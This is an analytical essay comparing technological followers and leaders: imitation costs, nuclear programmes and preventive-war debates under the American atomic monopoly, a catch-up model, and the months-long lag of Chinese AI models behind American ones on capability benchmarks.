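Dependence on the source did not keep every follower behind. Samsung licensed its first two DRAM designs and then worked on its own. Soviet dependence grew over time, because programs written for IBM-compatible machines tied users to IBM's architecture. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into microcode that outsiders could not read, so the CIA expected Soviet spies to target the company itself. China's chipmakers depend more on foreign equipment than on foreign designs. Export controls have made that dependence a handicap, but they have also given a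 leading chipmaker a strong reason to try Chinese tools, which Chinese toolmakers had lacked while ASML's machines were freely available.

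## Is following faster and cheaper than leading?

Followers can avoid repeating some of the leader's work, as Soviet designers did with Fuchs's description of the bomb, but one case cannot show how much following usually saves. Economists have found that imitators of ordinary commercial products spend on average about two-thirds of what the innovator spent and take a little over two-thirds of the time. But every state that followed the United States to the atomic bomb took longer than the Americans had.

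### Imitating a commercial product

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) was the first systematic attempt to measure what imitation costs. It covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating company estimated what an imitator would need.

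The figures cover every cost of bringing out a legal imitation, from applied research and prototypes to the factory and the first marketing, including the cost of working around any patent. Time runs from the start of a company's own research to its first sale. The results below come from Mansfield's review of the study in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

| | Average, relative to the innovator | Range that held about half of the products |
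|---|---|---|
| Cost of imitation | 0.65 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Time to imitate | 0.70 | 0.40 to 1.00 |

The other half of the products fell outside these ranges, so the averages are a poor guide to any one product. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield found that in many of these cases the innovator had a technological edge, often because of long experience with related products. This know-how was not in the patents, and competitors could not get it quickly. A lack of much the same kind of tacit knowledge slowed some nuclear programmes.

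Drugs are relatively cheap to imitate, because a competitor can often work out what a new drug contains and begin making it. An imitator of a new airliner, however, may have to spend as much and take as long as the first company did (Scherer, 2015). China's slow progress with jet engines and advanced chips suggests that both are more like airliners than drugs.

Patents made less difference than know-how. Companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitating a product by a median of 11 per cent. The figure was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

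The study probably makes imitation look somewhat easier than it is, because most of the figures come from imitators who succeeded and exclude companies that tried and gave up. The imitators could also buy equipment and hire staff on an open market, which the Soviet computer makers could not.

The time ratio does not measure the lag, because an imitator seldom starts on the same day as the innovator. If the innovator needs D years and the imitator starts s years later, the innovator finishes after D years and the average imitator after s + 0.7D, so:

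lag = s − 0.3D

For a product that took ten years to develop, an average imitator that waits until the product goes on sale will be seven years behind. To finish at the same time, the imitator would have to start within the first three years, before there is a finished product to imitate.

The American bomb project took about three and a half years. A follower that started after Hiroshima and needed 70 per cent of that time would have tested a bomb in early 1948. The Soviet government set itself a deadline close to that date and missed it by some twenty months.

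### How long the bomb took each state

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, dates each nuclear project from the government's decision to build a bomb. His starting dates for Britain and France are a year earlier than MacKenzie and Spinardi's. The table combines his figures with the interval between each state's first atomic and first hydrogen test.

| State | Decision | Years to first atomic test | Years from atomic to hydrogen test |
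|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | 4 (6 to a two-stage bomb) |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | 5 |
| France | 1954 | 6 | 8 |
| China | 1955 | 9 | 3 |

The followers took about 1.3 to 3 times as long as the United States to reach a first atomic test, though all of them knew a bomb was possible and some had a description of one. Neither advantage did much to speed up production of uranium-235 or plutonium, and the followers had smaller industries than the United States.

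Follower states did better with the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all took less time than the United States to get from the first atomic test to the first hydrogen test, and only France took longer. By then each follower had its own plants and experienced designers, and the American test of 1952 had shown that a hydrogen bomb would work.

Part of China's advantage comes from counting from each country's first atomic test. The Americans spent several years after 1945 on a hydrogen bomb design that failed, and President Truman did not order a full effort until January 1950. They then needed less than three years, about as long as China took after its first atomic test. Chinese physicists had also begun work on the theory of the hydrogen bomb before that test.

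Later nuclear projects were slower than early ones, which suggests that following did not become easier as knowledge spread. Hymans lists 17 states that set out to build a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started from 1970 onwards, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average, ranging from five for South Africa to 29 for North Korea. The outcome of Iran's project was still undecided when Hymans wrote, a quarter of a century after it began.

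No state on Hymans's list has built a bomb in less than three years, which contradicts a common view of how hard it is. He quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society with enough talent, money and determination could do it in that time.

A lack of money does not explain the slowdown. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium. On average, the states that failed started with a higher income per head than those that succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, is not the main reason either, because its inspections were weak until the 1990s and the slowdown began well before then.

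Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, blames management. He argues that a bomb project runs well when scientists and engineers control their own work. Most early projects were in states whose institutions kept political leaders from interfering in technical decisions, while many later ones were in states where a ruler could interfere at will.

China seems to be an exception. It was poor and in political turmoil, but it tested a bomb three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who valued expertise above political loyalty. China's nuclear submarine project was still unfinished when Mao's Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and it suffered badly as its experts were sent to do farm labour.

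The Soviet project fits this account only partly, because its physicists had considerable freedom in their research but worked under Beria's supervision. The early group also included the world's leading industrial powers, and income per head may not reflect a country's experience in building complicated plants. Hymans warns that lists of nuclear projects are unreliable, because governments hide their intentions and scholars disagree about when a project began. He still finds the same slowdown in the other lists.

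### Races between rivals

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union thought important for military power or prestige. He wanted to know how large a lead the front-runner in a future AI race might have. The dates and question marks in the table are his. An ICBM is a missile that can reach another continent, and a MIRV is a set of warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target.

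| State | Atomic bomb | Hydrogen bomb | Satellite launch | Human spaceflight | ICBM | MIRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 1958 | 1961 | 1959 | 1970 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 1957 | 1961 | 1960 | 1975 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1957 | 1971 | – | 1968 | 1979 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 1965 | – | 1985 | 1985 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 1970 | 2003 | 1971 | 2007 |
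| India | 1974 | 1998 | 1980 | – | 2012 | 2014 |
| Israel | 1979? | ? | 1988 | – | 2008 | 2008? |
| Pakistan | 1998 | – | – | – | – | – |
| North Korea | 2006 | – | 1998? | – | 2006 | – |
| South Africa | 1979? | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Gap between first and second (months)** | 49 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 60 |

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to the book, summarises the result as a gap of a few months to a few years between a leading project and those behind it. That is a fair reading of the bottom row, but some of the gaps depend on what counts as success. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but his 36-month gap fits only the two-stage bomb of November 1955. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and an American flight that did not reach orbit, and an American first went into orbit ten months after Gagarin. Hymans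 dates North Korea's first successful nuclear test to 2009 because he counts the 2006 attempt as a failure.

The bottom row also provides little evidence about following. The United States and the Soviet Union were working on satellites, spaceflight and long-range missiles at the same time, and neither waited to see the other's result. The next state to arrive is a better example of a follower. It came five to nine years after the leader in five of the technologies and 42 years after in human spaceflight. Even these lags can make following look easier than it was, because Britain bought its long-range missiles of 1968 from the United States.

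Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison for AI, because nobody has to build a factory to use them. Codebreakers working for the British government discovered two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academic researchers who didn't know about this work discovered the same ideas a few years later and published them in 1976 and 1978.

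### A model of catching up

The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published a simple model of catching up in 1966. Let T be the level of technology at the frontier and A the follower's level. The follower improves at a speed proportional to the gap:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

The left side is how fast A is rising, and φ (phi) measures how quickly the follower absorbs what the leader already knows. In Nelson and Phelps's version, φ rises with the education of the follower's workforce. If φ is 0.25 a year and the frontier stands still, the follower closes about 22 per cent of the remaining gap each year.

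Suppose instead that the frontier grows at a constant rate λ (lambda). A follower far below it moves quickly because the gap is large, and slows down as it gets closer. In the long run it grows at the same rate as the frontier, so its level stays a fixed fraction of the frontier's. At that point dA/dt equals λA, and the equation becomes:

λA = φ(T − A)

Solving this for the ratio of the two levels gives the steady state:

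A/T = φ / (φ + λ)

The lag, L, is the number of years since the frontier was where the follower is now. During those years the frontier grew by a factor of e^(λL), so T/A = e^(λL). Taking logarithms and putting in the steady state gives:

L = ln(1 + λ/φ) / λ

The table works this out for a follower with φ = 0.25 and a frontier that grows at different speeds.

| Growth rate of the frontier (λ) | Follower's level, as a share of the frontier | Lag (years) |
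|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 3.6 |
| 0.10 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 2.2 |
| 1.00 | 20% | 1.6 |

When the frontier moves faster, the follower is fewer years behind but has a smaller share of the leader's capability. At λ = 0.05, it is 3.6 years behind and almost level in capability. At λ = 0.5, it is 2.2 years behind, but the frontier triples in that time, so the follower has about a third of the leader's capability. A government that tracked only the lag in years would wrongly conclude that its position had improved.

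In the model, a larger gap always makes the follower move faster. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this, comparing a follower to a racing cyclist who loses the shelter of the riders ahead after falling too far back. The leader may have moved to equipment and methods that a follower far behind cannot use. East Germany's experience supports him, since stolen technology raised productivity most in branches of industry that were already close to the West German level. If φ falls as the gap grows, a state that waits too long may never get near the frontier.

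The model also assumes that the frontier moves smoothly. KatjaGrace points out that a large gap between projects can open through a sudden jump in capability or through one project growing faster than the others for some time. After a jump, the follower is further behind in both years and capability until it has absorbed the new technology.

### Why the model has no Samsung

A follower in this equation never overtakes the leader. All its progress comes from the gap and would stop if the gap closed. A/T stays below 1 for any φ as long as the frontier is moving.

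Memory chips show how much this model leaves out. The capacity of the newest chip grew 64-fold between the 64K chip of 1980 and the 4M chip of 1989, so λ was about 0.46 a year. At that pace, a firm needs a φ of about 0.8 to stay one year behind and about 3.8 to stay three months behind. No value of φ gives a lag of zero, yet Japanese firms were first to market with the 64K chip, and Samsung was first with the 16M.

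Both did research on chips that the leader had not yet made, by working on two generations at once. Adding a term for a follower's own research, which raises its level at a rate g, changes the equation to:

dA/dt = φ(T − A) + gA

If the follower's own research rate (g) is lower than the leader's (λ), the follower settles at φ / (φ + λ − g) of the frontier, where φ is the rate at which it copies. With φ = 0.25 and λ = 0.46, a follower that only copies reaches 35 per cent. If its own research adds 0.3 a year, it reaches 61 per cent. It draws level only if g equals λ, and overtakes if g is larger.

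The equation also leaves out the leader's mistakes and the follower's effect on the frontier. American firms mishandled the 64K chip, Toshiba and NEC chose the wrong memory cell, and price competition drove most American firms out of the market. A does not measure cost either, though low costs won the Japanese firms and then Samsung much of their market.

Speed of execution also mattered, but American and Japanese companies disagreed about how much. American companies estimated that in 1985 they took 6 per cent longer than their Japanese competitors to bring out an innovation and spent 10 per cent more. Japanese companies estimated that the Americans took 18 per cent longer and spent 23 per cent more. In electrical equipment, the Americans saw almost no difference in time, while the Japanese thought American firms took 42 per cent longer.

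The savings Mansfield measured therefore apply mainly while a follower still has something to copy. Close to the frontier, it has to pay for its own research as well as factories, as Samsung did when it outspent Toshiba.

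## How dangerous was it to be behind?

States that followed the United States to the atomic bomb risked attack, whereas chipmakers that followed a leader risked their money. For four years the United States could have bombed Soviet cities without fear of an atomic reply, and it kept a large advantage for most of the next two decades. It never attacked the Soviet Union, and neither country attacked China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, though officials in both considered it. During its monopoly, the United States held back partly because of a weakness that Soviet leaders could not see.

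### Bombs and bombers

The American arsenal was much smaller than most people supposed. The official counts in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and, from 1946 on, are for the middle of the year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but the official ones come from the government's own records and are more reliable. The last column shows how many B-29s had the special bomb bay and other changes needed to carry an atomic bomb.

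| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count | Bombers able to carry one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 15 (August) |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 22 or 23 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 23 to 35 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | About 35 in the first half |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | More than 120 (January) |

The United States could not have used even these bombs quickly. In early 1948 a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one, and when tension rose over Berlin that March, the only trained team was in the Pacific for tests. Delivering the first bomb to the bomber base in New Mexico would have taken an estimated five days. Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attack, had six trained atomic crews that January. The aviator Charles Lindbergh flew with its crews for ten weeks that year and reported that its average pilot was less skilled than an airline pilot.

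Secrecy slowed the preparations. Converting a B-29 cost only $32,500, but mechanics waited up to six months for permission to do the work. In April 1947, General Curtis LeMay, who ran Air Force research, asked Groves how many bombs there were. Groves answered that he forced himself to forget the numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only a few people knew.

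Stalin did not know either. Fuchs had told Moscow in 1945 how fast the Americans were making bomb material, but he could not have known how slowly they would turn it into weapons after the war.

### What the planners expected

In early 1946, American planners wanted 196 atomic bombs to attack 20 Soviet cities. They did not know that the United States had at most nine. They expected the attack to cut Soviet aircraft production by 90 per cent and steel production by 36 per cent, and to lose up to 35 per cent of the bombers. In Pincher, a plan from that spring, 17 Allied divisions faced 113 Soviet divisions and 84 more from Soviet satellites. Its planners expected to lose most of continental Europe and fight on from Britain.

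By early 1949 the plan in force, Trojan, assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities, including eight to Moscow and seven to Leningrad. The first 25 would fall nine days after a war began. A committee of senior officers from all three services, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, examined what the attack would achieve and reported in May.

Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that the planned American atomic bombing of the Soviet Union would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure up to four million more. They expected that it would not make the Soviet government surrender or loosen its hold on the population. Most Soviet people would see the bombing as proof of their government's propaganda and become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance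 rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would weaken it later.

The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining whether the bombers could get through. Even its highest estimate of deaths was about a tenth of the number of Soviet people killed in the Second World War, which the Soviet Union had won.

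The committee nevertheless favoured using the bomb early if war came, because nothing else could quickly do serious damage to Soviet industry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, accepted most of its findings, but they expected worse damage to oil refining and regarded the conclusions about morale as informed opinion. The committee had described a way of reducing Soviet strength at the start of a long war, with Western Europe likely to fall in the meantime.

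### Calls for preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Several prominent people proposed one against the Soviet Union, or an ultimatum that would have risked one.

Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. He later denied this, then admitted it. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that it was time to order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze its cities if it refused. The mathematician John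 von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, also favoured an early attack.

The idea of preventive war reached official papers but never became policy. In 1947 a board that had studied the American atomic tests for the Joint Chiefs recommended redefining aggression to include preparations for an atomic attack, so that a president could strike first. The proposal was narrower than preventive war because it required signs that an attack was coming. The war plans all assumed that the Soviet Union would start the fighting.

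The most open calls for preventive war came after the Soviet atomic test. In August 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was the weapon of dictators.

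### Why Washington did not attack

Truman's advisers had considered preventive war that April in NSC-68, a secret strategy review, and rejected it partly because they doubted it would work. They wrote that bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government give in, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Harmon's committee had reached a similar conclusion.

The Soviet army in effect held Western Europe hostage. An American attack would probably have given Stalin a reason to occupy the countries that the United States most wanted to protect, and the Americans would then have had to liberate them with few troops. The Army Air Forces alone had shrunk from 2.25 million people in August 1945 to about 300,000 by May 1947, because soldiers and their families wanted the war to be over.

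Allies were another obstacle. The B-29 could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and return, so planners counted on bases in Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa. British leaders wanted a say in what American bombers did from British airfields, because those airfields would make Britain a target. They would have been very unlikely to agree to an unprovoked attack.

NSC-68 also said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. It is hard to judge how much this mattered, because there were also military reasons for restraint. The best test came in 1954, when the United States had a far larger arsenal. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this went against every principle on which the nation rested.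 Eisenhower had wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the right moment, but in the winter of 1954–55 he approved a policy that ruled it out.

Moral objections therefore outlasted the shortage of bombs. By 1954, though, Soviet retaliation could have devastated allied cities and perhaps reached some American ones, so fear of it had begun to replace doubt about the results.

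Mistaken forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb also made it safer, because officials who believed they had until 1953 had less reason to consider acting in 1948.

### How Stalin behaved

In public, Stalin treated the bomb as unimportant. He told the journalist Alexander Werth in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, mocked the Americans for making the bomb a new religion. Gordin quotes him as saying that its secret "has long ceased to be a secret".

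Stalin also prepared for an attack. He kept a large army in Eastern Europe, within reach of the West, and in 1948 made air defence a separate service.

Stalin's foreign policy was cautious in some places and aggressive in others. Under American pressure, he withdrew Soviet troops from northern Iran in the spring of 1946 and stopped pressing for bases on the Turkish straits that autumn. But he tightened his control over Eastern Europe, and in February 1948 Czech communists took power with his support.

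The blockade of Berlin was Stalin's riskiest move. American, British and French forces held the western part of the city, which was surrounded by the Soviet occupation zone. When the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals, completing the blockade on 24 June 1948.

Truman sent B-29s to Britain in July, and Western newspapers treated them as an atomic threat. None of the aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and their crews believed they were on a training exercise. Truman also refused to give the Air Force custody of the bombs. The first bombers that could carry one did not arrive until July 1949, after the crisis.

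American leaders chose to supply West Berlin by air, though the Joint Chiefs concluded on 19 July 1948 that this could not work for long. About 300 American and British transport planes eventually carried more than 5,000 tons a day. Soviet fighters harassed them but did not try to shoot them down, and the Western powers did not try to force the roads open. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, more than three months before the first Soviet atomic test. He had besieged American forces for almost a year, and the United States had avoided fighting him despite its atomic monopoly.

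### Was the monopoly useful in diplomacy?

The first American attempt to use the bomb in diplomacy was not encouraging. At a conference in London in September 1945, Molotov asked James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked that he would use it if Molotov did not stop stalling. The conference ended without an agreement.

Historians disagree about how much the monopoly achieved after that. In 1965 Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman had counted on the bomb to make Moscow give way in Eastern Europe. Gregg Herken and John Lewis Gaddis have since emphasised how little Truman's government got from it. Marc Trachtenberg sees a larger, indirect benefit. He argues that Western governments, with few troops of their own, dared to build up a West German state against Soviet wishes because they relied on the American bomb. James Forrestal, the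 Secretary of Defense, made a similar argument in December 1947, when he wrote that the years before any rival could attack with such weapons were "our years of opportunity".

Holloway takes a middle position, arguing that the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened. This fits the Berlin crisis, when for months Stalin would neither use force nor back down. It also fits his approval of North Korea's plan to invade the South in the spring of 1950, when he mentioned the Soviet bomb and the communist victory in China as reasons to expect that the Americans would stay out.

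The American nuclear monopoly may have limited how far Stalin went, although he might have been just as cautious without it because his country was exhausted. There is little sign that it made him retreat in Europe, where he gave up no territory that his army had occupied in 1945 and that he meant to keep.

### After the first test

The Soviet Union had one bomb in August 1949, while the United States was building more than a hundred a year. The table shows how the two arsenals grew. The American numbers are official, and the Soviet ones are estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) also used the council's figures in its charts.

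| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) | Ratio | State of the competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 to 1 | First Soviet test |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 to 1 | Truman orders a full hydrogen-bomb effort |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 to 1 | First Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,600 | 12 to 1 | Both sides have a few intercontinental missiles |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 | 5 to 1 | American missiles far outnumber Soviet ones |
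| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 | 2 to 1 | Soviet intercontinental missiles reach similar numbers |

The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell throughout, but the gap grew from about 170 warheads in 1949 to about 25,000 in 1965. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Even the American numbers were long uncertain. In the 1980s Norris, Cochran and Arkin put the 1950 stockpile at 700, more than twice the figure the government later released.

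Hydrogen bombs widened the gap further. Between 1953 and 1955 the number of American weapons roughly doubled, but by the Department of Energy's figures their total explosive power rose almost fortyfold, from 73 to 2,880 megatons. (A megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT.)

The Soviet bomb made an American attack less attractive, but the American arsenal grew so fast that an attack would have been many times deadlier. In 1949, Harmon's committee thought an attack could kill 2.7 million people. In 1955, American planners expected a full attack on the Soviet Union and its allies to kill 60 million. The 1961 plan implied 285 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China.

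The Soviet Union also needed years before it could be sure of retaliating. Most early Soviet bombers had short range and depended on a few known airfields. The Cato Institute (2013) describes the Soviet arsenal of the 1950s as still small and vulnerable to an American strike. Kaplan's *To Kill Nations* traces how hydrogen bombs and missiles gradually made American forces vulnerable too between 1950 and 1965.

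The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to hide his country's weakness by bluffing. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many American experts came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. In 1961 American intelligence established that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles ready for use and the United States about forty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The bluff may have discouraged an attack while Washington believed it, but it also gave the Americans a reason to build missiles faster.

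American officials then considered striking first again. In September 1961, during a second crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen of President Kennedy's staff outlined a surprise attack by a small force of bombers on Soviet nuclear bases. He thought it had a fair chance of success, but warned that a few surviving Soviet weapons could still kill millions of Americans. Kennedy did not pursue it.

The Soviet Union gained a more secure deterrent only in the later 1960s, as it put large numbers of missiles into underground silos and on submarines. It drew level with the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970 and in total warheads in the late 1970s. It had needed four years to match the first American test and more than twenty to reach rough parity.

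### China between two enemies

China was exposed for longer, and to both of the strongest nuclear powers. In the 1950s, American officials threatened it with atomic weapons over Korea and again over islands near Taiwan. Its alliance with Moscow then broke down, and Soviet advisers left in 1960, four years before China's first nuclear test.

Kennedy took the Chinese programme more seriously than Truman had taken the Soviet one. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also discussed sabotage by agents from Taiwan, and air raids.

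A State Department study of April 1964 argued against striking China's nuclear facilities because a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and the risk of war, and China could rebuild. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed with him that a Chinese test was preferable to an unprovoked American attack. They left open the possibility of a joint operation with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador seemed to regard the test as inevitable.

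Gordin notes that American intelligence was good enough for Washington to announce China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place on 16 October 1964. But analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, and China used uranium-235. A raid on the plant where they thought China was making plutonium would not have affected the first bomb. Analysts had made a similar mistake about the Soviet project in 1949, when they were looking for a heavy-water reactor.

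The greater danger to China came five years after its nuclear test. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, and more fighting followed that summer. On 18 August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. Other hints reached Eastern European governments and the Western press.

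China had at most a few dozen nuclear weapons at the time, and its missiles could not reach Moscow. President Nixon had already told his advisers that the United States could not allow China to be "smashed" in a war with the Soviet Union, and his government made it known that it would not approve of an attack. In September Zhou Enlai, the Chinese prime minister, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October. Chinese leaders were still worried enough to leave the capital that month and put their missile forces on alert.

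Nobody has shown whether Moscow seriously intended to attack China. If it was bluffing, the threat brought China to negotiate but won the Soviet Union little else. Over time, the threat also pushed China towards the United States. Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 confirmed that shift.

### What protected the followers

Britain and France had the easiest position, because the leader was their ally and its forces shielded them from the Soviet Union while they caught up. The Soviet Union and China had to rely on their large armies, which could have inflicted heavy losses on an attacker, and on being too big for anyone to expect a quick surrender.

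Smaller followers have been less safe. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. None of these states could threaten its attacker as the Soviet army threatened Western Europe. A state already at war also has less reason to hesitate before attacking. During the Second World War, Norwegian commandos and American bombers attacked a plant in Norway that made heavy water for the German nuclear project.

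Luck also played a part in the Soviet case. The American stockpile stayed tiny partly because the American programme was in disorder after the war, and Stalin could not have planned on that. The airlift kept Berlin supplied, although the American military chiefs had expected it to fail, and no Soviet fighter pilot caused a battle by shooting down a transport plane. If the airlift had failed, Truman would have had to choose between leaving the city and fighting for it.

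These accidents and Truman's character can't fully explain why the United States didn't attack, since later presidents with many more bombs also decided against it. The Soviet Union's size and its position in Europe probably protected it from a deliberate attack throughout the American nuclear monopoly. They gave less protection against a war that neither side intended, and Stalin risked one in 1948 without knowing how few bombs the Americans had.

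## Can frontier AI be followed the way these technologies were?

The clearest followers in frontier AI are Chinese developers, and they have stayed much closer to the leader than the Soviet Union did in atomic weapons. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. The Soviet lag was 49 months. Chinese developers can get most of the knowledge they need quickly, but they are short of advanced chips, and the supply of chips limits AI projects much as the supply of uranium and plutonium limited the early bomb projects.

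### How many months behind?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. It measures China's lag on each day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. The shortest lag was four months.

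Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run. The leading American models are closed. According to a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of leading open-weight models with those of frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as American models from four months earlier. The institute also had models carry out long attacks on simulated company networks by themselves. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human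 expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, though it trusts the network result less because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Estimates for a single model can differ even more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates several lags for Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. The table lists these lags with the other estimates.

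| Comparison | How the lag is measured | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | Time since American models had its score | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Chinese models, same index | Distance between trend lines | 2.9 |
| Open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch's index | Time since closed models had their score | 4 on average |
| GLM-5.2, AISI's hacking tests | Age of the American models it matched | 4 to 7 |
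| Kimi K3, Epoch's index (preliminary score) | Time since American models had its score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Chinese models since 2023, Epoch's index | Time since American models had their score | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Chinese models, Epoch's index | Forecast time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11, range 8.7 to 14.4 |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests explains the shortest lags. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, using software tools by itself. Chinese models are strong at both. Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below an American model seven months older. Epoch's index covers more kinds of work and is a better guide to general ability, so its lag of about five months for Kimi K3 is more reliable than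 the figure of one and a half months.

The longest estimate of the lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position, while most estimates count the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The two differ when the frontier jumps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was one of the largest jumps in hacking skill that the British institute had seen, and a backward-looking comparison leaves it out until a Chinese model comes near it. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and forecast a match in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. The forecast depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on the trend continuing.

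Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models show the same effect. These models were four months behind the frontier in time and 8 points behind in score. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months.

Release dates also affect estimates of the American lead. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, while Chinese companies tend to release models as soon as they can. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason, but that figure is the writer's guess.

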